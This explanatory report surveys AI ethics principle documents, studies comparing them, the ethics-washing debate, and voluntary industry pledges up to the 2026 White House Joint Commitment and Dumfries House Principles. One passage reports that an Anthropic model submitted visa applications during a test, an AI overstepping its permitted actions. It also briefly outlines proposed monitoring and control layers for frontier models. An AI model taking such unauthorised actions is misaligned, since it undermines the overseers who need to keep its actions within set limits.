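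In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an article that would have required developers and users of every AI system to make their "best efforts" to follow six of the seven requirements, all but accountability. Negotiators later removed the article. A best-efforts duty to be fair would have been difficult to enforce, but it would have given regulators some authority over the many systems that the high-risk rules don't cover.

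### Ten other documents

The documents below appeared over the same few years. IEEE is an international association of engineers, and UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

| Document | Issuer and date | Distinctive provision | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Declaration | Amnesty International and Access Now, May 2018 | Applies existing human rights law on discrimination to machine learning | Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it |
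| Montreal Declaration | Université de Montréal, December 2018 | Ten principles, including solidarity, written after public workshops | The university opened it for people and organizations to sign |
| Model AI Governance Framework | Singapore's data protection regulator, January 2019 | Matches the degree of human involvement to how likely and how severe harm is | Singapore added a testing toolkit in 2022 and a version for generative AI in 2024 |
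| Ethically Aligned Design | IEEE, first full edition March 2019 | Asks engineers to treat human well-being as a measure of success | IEEE developed technical standards from it, including one on ethics in system design (2021) |
| Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Japanese government, March 2019 | Includes education and fair competition | The government built its 2024 guidelines for business on them |
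| Beijing AI Principles | Beijing Academy of AI with universities and companies, May 2019 | Urges caution about uses with a huge impact on jobs | The national principles soon overshadowed them |
| Governance Principles for New Generation AI | Chinese government expert committee, June 2019 | Calls for "agile governance" that adapts as AI changes | Regulators issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI from 2022 |
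| AI ethical principles | US Defense Department, February 2020 | Staff must be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways | The department wrote them into its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons |
| Rome Call for AI Ethics | The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, February 2020 | Microsoft and IBM signed alongside the Church | Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023 |
| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO, November 2021 | Opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | Dozens of countries have used UNESCO's method to assess their readiness |

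Issuers did the most with their principles when they had authority over someone. Singapore could build a test, the Pentagon could instruct its own staff, and China's regulators could write rules. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles* describes the same sequence more generally, with governments issuing principles until about 2020, then writing detailed guidelines and aligning the principles with other laws. But this sequence does not show that the principles caused the laws. China's binding rules, for example, came from its internet regulator, not from the committee that wrote the 2019 list of principles.

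*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* examined which guidelines Chinese scholars cite. Of the works it sampled, 40 referred to the EU expert group's guidelines, 37 to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, and 21 to China's own national principles. Fewer than 21 referred to the Beijing AI Principles.

Unlike most of the other documents, the Toronto Declaration starts from human rights law, which already has treaties, courts, and people with a claim to a remedy. Ethics lists usually leave open who owes what to whom. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) notes that the Toronto Declaration sets out at length what discrimination means under international law, while most documents only use the word. The drawback is that human rights treaties bind states and reach companies only through what states require of them. They also cover matters such as energy use less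 fully. The rights approach eventually produced a binding treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, asked a committee to study possible rules for AI, and *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) surveyed the existing soft law for it. A successor committee drafted the treaty, which covers AI and human rights and opened for signature in September 2024.

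### Counting the principles

As lists of AI principles multiplied, researchers began to ask whether they agreed. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich made one of the earliest large comparisons, covering 84 documents. They took 27 from four web pages that collected such texts, found 28 through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles," and found 17 by following up references. They then added 12 that had come out by April 23, 2019.

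One researcher tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 labels, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those into groups and ended up with 11 principles. Five of them appeared in more than half of the documents:

| Principle | Documents out of 84 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% |
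| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Sustainability appeared in 14, and solidarity in only six. The study is often cited as evidence of a global consensus, but it also found that the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out.

Documents that call for transparency ask for different things. The 2022 preprint of *Worldwide AI Ethics*, by Corrêa and colleagues, contrasts two of them. A framework from the research arm of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, calls for a right to know and for audits of algorithms, which may mean a review by outsiders. It doesn't ask for explanations tailored to different audiences. A guide from the consultancy PwC does, and says people should be able to "look under the hood", but it doesn't mention audits. The Finnish IT company Tieto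 wanted its systems to explain themselves, a standard a firm could meet without letting an inspector in. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection authorities and nonprofits were the main supporters of audits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions.

Two reasonable definitions of fairness can be mathematically incompatible. US courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the person's race, which could be true at the same time.

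A document that asks only for "fairness" does not specify which kind a court should choose when it uses a program to predict reoffending. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 300 of the 1,000 in another. The program flags 500 people in the first group, of whom 300 reoffend, and 300 in the second, of whom 180 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the flags are correct and the program misses 40% of reoffenders. But among people who do not reoffend, it wrongly flags 40% in the first group (200 of 500) and 17% in the second (120 of 700). When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot make all of these figures equal.

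### Why the comparisons disagree

*Principled AI*, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020), covered 36 prominent documents and found eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97%, and transparency in 94%. Jobin and colleagues had found privacy in only 56% of the documents they studied. Fjeld's group chose well-known texts and sorted them under broad themes, which both raise the percentages, so the agreement a study finds depends partly on its selection and categories.

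In 2019, Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls reduced 47 principles from six documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles, to five. Four were the traditional principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The fifth was explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it. Explicability is a sensible addition because a loan applicant cannot question a model as a patient can question a doctor. The scheme is easy to remember, but any two lists will look alike if the headings are general enough.

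The lists were not independent of one another either. The five principles had already appeared in *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), whose 13 authors included Vayena, later a co-author of the Zurich study, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Floridi and Rossi also sat on the EU expert group, whose four ethical principles closely match the AI4People five without beneficence. The Zurich study then counted both the AI4People framework and the EU guidelines among its 84 documents. Some of the convergence therefore comes from the same people repeating themselves. That may be how a consensus forms, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups.

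Corrêa and colleagues conducted the largest of these comparisons. They combined two public collections, removed duplicates, and searched the web for more documents, ending up with 200 from 37 countries. One team member then rechecked all of them against a common set of categories, which made the coding consistent but dependent on one person's judgment. They found 17 groups of principles, and the leading ones were much the same as in earlier studies. Almost two-thirds of the documents dated from 2017 to 2019.

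The totals combine groups with different priorities. Transparency was the main concern of government documents, at 89.5%, while companies most often promised reliability, at 87.5%, and campaign groups asked for fairness, at 88.2%. These priorities suit the groups that hold them. A company's customers already pay for reliability, whereas fairness may require it to change a profitable product. References to human rights are less predictable. According to the preprint's account of *Principled AI*, 88% of company documents mentioned human rights, against 46% of government ones. This is weak evidence because the shares represent only about seven documents out of eight and six out of 13, but companies may also find it easier to cite treaties that do not bind them directly.

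The review also found that about 98% of the 200 documents contained only non-binding guidance, and only 2% offered practical tools for carrying out their principles. Only 111 defined AI. Even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules.

### What the counts leave out

All of these studies depend on what the researchers could find and read. The Zurich group worked in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and Corrêa's team in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Neither could read a document that existed only in Chinese, Arabic or Hindi. Of the 200 documents in the larger review, 58 came from the United States, 11 from China and one from all of Africa. China published more AI research papers than the United States in 2019, so its small share reflects the search more than Chinese interest in the subject.

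Corrêa and colleagues make a similar point about Africa, where 17 of the African Union's 55 members already had data protection and privacy laws. A search for AI guidelines misses countries that have dealt with some of the same problems through such laws. Collecting more documents would not be enough to fix this, since Europe and North America still dominated the 2023 review, which was more than twice the size of the Zurich study.

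Counting also gives every document the same weight. A list of under 500 words counts as much as IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which runs to nearly 300 pages, and a consultancy's brochure counts as much as a recommendation that 46 governments have adopted. A principle also scores the same whether a document mentions it in passing or sets out a detailed procedure for it. The counts can show which words had become standard in AI ethics by 2019, but not how many issuers would have accepted the same decision about a particular system.

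## The charge of ethics washing and the evidence on whether voluntary pledges work

Around 2018, critics began to call some of these documents ethics washing, meaning that companies or governments use ethical statements to look responsible or to hold off regulation without changing their conduct. The term echoes "greenwashing," which means exaggerating a product's environmental benefits. It covers three independent complaints: that principles delay laws, that they are too general to guide anyone's work, and that nothing happens to those who ignore them.

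### Whether principles delay laws

Ben Wagner, a technology policy researcher, made the complaint about delay in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). He argued that when governments were unable or unwilling to regulate, ethics became the easy option and suited companies that preferred to regulate themselves. With so many frameworks available, a company could also go "ethics shopping" for one that fitted what it already did.

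Wagner wanted companies to keep working on ethics, and he proposed six conditions for taking their commitments seriously. Outsiders should take part early and regularly, and an independent body should oversee the commitment. The company should explain how it reaches decisions, and it should keep to a stable list of standards and be able to justify why it chose them. The commitment should not replace fundamental rights, and it should state how it relates to existing law and what happens when the two conflict. Google's 2018 code, which the company interpreted by itself and later rewrote, fails at least the conditions on oversight and stability.

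Thomas Metzinger was one of the few ethicists on the EU's expert group. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*, an April 2019 newspaper article, he wrote that he and the machine learning researcher Urs Bergmann had spent months drafting red lines for the group's guidelines. They wanted to rule out lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By Metzinger's account, the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable," and then industry representatives and others who wanted a positive vision insisted on removing "red lines" as well. The published guidelines list "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger concluded that industry was cultivating ethical debate to buy time, though he also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

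This is only one participant's account, but it is specific about who asked for what. His larger claim, that industry was using ethics to delay effective regulation, has held up less well. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended banning mass-scale scoring of individuals. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's ban on social scoring took effect in February 2025. The ban applies when scoring people on their social behavior or personal traits leads to bad treatment that is either disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. The Commission's draft covered only public authorities, but the final ban also covers companies. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

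Metzinger's other two red lines did not become bans in the Act. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons. But the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so lawmakers would probably have made this exception however firmly the expert group had worded its guidelines. The Act also does not ban AI that people cannot understand or control, though it requires human oversight of high-risk systems and risk assessments for the most capable general-purpose models.

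The United States fits Wagner's argument better. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained promises from leading AI developers, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) says the companies intended these to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress had passed no such law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a newer pledge of September 2026 as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposed. Pledges can't easily be blamed for the deadlock, since Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law. Still, they gave politicians who did not want a law something to offer instead.

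### Whether principles can guide decisions

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute took up the complaint about generality in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He observed that AI ethics was converging on principles much like those of medical ethics, which are just as general. They work in medicine, he argued, because doctors have four things that AI developers lack:

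| | Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and duties | Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and must put patients' interests first | Developers work mainly for companies and have no comparable duty to the people their systems affect |
| History and norms | The profession has long traditions and detailed codes of good conduct | Developers come from many fields and share no such tradition |
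| Methods | Ethics committees, review boards and past cases help turn principles into decisions | Few methods have a record of doing this |
| Accountability | Doctors can lose their license or face a malpractice suit | Developers have no license to lose, and injured people have few routes to a remedy |

The difference in aims may be the hardest to remove. A doctor and a patient usually want the same outcome, whereas a company that sells hiring software works for the employer, not for the applicants it ranks. Mittelstadt is a little generous to medicine, where doctors also face commercial pressure and where the United States required ethical review of research only after scandals. One could also reply that medicine had to build its institutions, and that AI developers could build some too. Mittelstadt himself suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

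Researchers use the term "principles-to-practice gap" for the distance between a general principle and a decision that an engineer or manager can take from it. A team told to make a loan model "transparent" still has to decide whether to explain every refusal, publish the model's error rates, or switch to a simpler model that makes more mistakes. In *From What to How* (2020), Jessica Morley and colleagues, including Luciano Floridi, looked for help with such choices and sorted just over a hundred tools and methods by ethical principle and stage of development. Most of the tools were for explaining or checking a system already built, and few helped people decide whether to build it at all. Many were also hard to use without extra work.

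Better tools help only if employers give staff time to use them. Michael Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 people who worked on AI products. Participants described fairness work as improvised and dependent on individuals who pushed for it. They thought a checklist could give those individuals some backing, but warned that people might tick the boxes without thinking. A company can bring its practice closer to its principles by turning them into requirements and giving someone the job of applying them. Microsoft's internal standard, for example, led it to withdraw its emotion-recognition features.

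### Whether anyone pays for ignoring them

Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) reviewed 22 guidelines. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80% of them, and Hagendorff noticed that engineers already had technical methods for pursuing these aims. The guidelines seldom discussed the political abuse of AI or the poorly paid people who label its training data. He also found that they had no means of enforcement, so breaking them usually had no consequences. He asked whether such documents change individuals' decisions and answered, "No, most often not."

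He relied on an experiment by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018), who tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios about ethical decisions at work. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and observed no effect from the code.

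The experiment is useful evidence, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Hagendorff's. The participants answered questions about imaginary situations, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect. More importantly, the experiment tested whether reading a code changes a person's judgment. Most company codes that have changed anything did so when a reviewer or manager used them to stop a project, which an experiment on individuals cannot measure.

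Defenders of soft law also argue that shared terms make later rules easier to write, as when EU lawmakers borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system, and that published promises give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Google's employees, for example, could point to the company's published principles when they objected to military work. Voluntary standards sometimes become law. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that new legislation increasingly includes such documents in its reporting requirements. A California law of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

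In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti warned critics against "ethics bashing", her term for dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse it. In her view, companies that use ethics as public relations and critics who reject it as nothing more make a similar mistake, because both treat it as a tool and forget that it is a way of working out what people ought to do. Critics of AI companies also need moral reasoning, since someone who says that a government should ban social scoring is making a moral argument and cannot rely on existing law to show what the law should be. But Bietti's defense of moral reasoning is not a reason to trust any particular company code.

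### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The 2023 White House commitments are a better test of voluntary pledges than most sets of principles because they named specific actions. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple the following year. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and publishing reports on what models can and cannot do. In the September text, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than the company's current best, so they did not apply to models it was already selling.

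In 2025, researchers scored all 16 companies on whether public evidence showed that they met each commitment. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was about 50%. At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight commitments, and at least one scored zero on five. The six highest scorers, all at 60% or above, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. Scores were lowest by far for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

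A company that scored zero here may still have protected its models, because the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and security teams have good reasons to keep some details private. But the public cannot tell secret compliance from no compliance, which is a serious weakness in a promise meant to build trust. The scores also don't show whether the commitments caused any of the good conduct. The early signatories were mostly large developers with safety staff, and they might have tested their models anyway. Still, some companies did most of what they had promised, which contradicts the view that companies treat all pledges as empty. Apple and OpenAI had agreed to the same text but scored differently, so a signature alone reveals little about a company's conduct.

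### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It came after several AI security incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over which OpenAI faced a lawsuit. The document describes four layers of protection for each company:

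- internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking or wrongly entering computer systems
- an outside auditor
- an independent board committee to review compliance

The Joint Commitment is more practical than most early principle sets because it at least identifies who should check developers' safety measures, which the Asilomar AI Principles left open. Its wording is weaker, however. Asilomar's rule on self-improving systems used "must." In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, points out that the 2026 signatories only "believe each company should" adopt the four layers. The document uses "will" once, for a promise to meet regularly and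 set standards. Martin also finds it less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

In December, the companies added deadlines in an agreement with the White House's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day more easily than whether it has kept a promise to be fair. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company could hire one on time but give it little access.

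The White House has announced no penalty for missing the deadlines. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented it as a start, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing the most advanced AI unanswered.

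Critics objected most to who sets the terms. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) contends that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Martin objects that a company that slows down to make its models safer uses staff and computing power that could have made them more capable, and the accord does nothing to make that choice profitable. This is the most convincing criticism because it applies even to executives who want to keep their word.

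The government could still put pressure on companies without a statute. In October an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the task force's first action. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." A company that sells to the government may take such a warning seriously. But officials can apply this pressure unevenly and drop it whenever their priorities change.

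### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

Just over nine weeks after the White House accord, a much older style of document reappeared. On December 4, 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts international policy discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles at a Buckingham Palace reception. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and confidential talks followed. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, several of which closely resemble statements from 2017 and 2018:

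| Subject | Early principle set | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible" (Asilomar, 2017) | "The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly" |
| Accountability | "Be accountable to people" (Google, 2018) | "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate" |
| Safety | "Be built and tested for safety" (Google, 2018) | "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design" |
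| Advanced AI | Self-improving systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures" (Asilomar, 2017) | "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" |

The mention of burdens is a substantive addition, and the text includes a warning that data centers built without consulting local people may not be politically sustainable. On advanced AI, though, the 2026 heading is less demanding than its predecessor from nine years earlier, when such systems were hypothetical. The "practical implications" under each heading are more specific. One of them, according to Thesis9, is that people should be able to appeal to a person when AI has played a part in a grave decision affecting them, such as one about medical care, schooling or a court case. The principles do not create a body to check whether companies provide such an appeal.

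It is also unclear whether any company committed to the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions no signing. It describes a reception for people who "contributed to the development of the Principles," including participants from those companies and Amazon. The King's Foundation, which hosted the September meeting, uses similar language in D'Cruz's *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (2026). The organizers' version is safer to rely on. The distinction matters because a company that only helped with the wording can answer a charge of breaking its word by saying it never agreed to every line.

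Demis Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chairman, said in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) that the initiative "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers still had to put them into practice, starting by establishing who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Mittelstadt raised the same problem seven years earlier. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles, but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens.

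Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended the reception while pursuing a separate plan for international limits on AI. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), he wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He has warned that waiting until then would be too slow.
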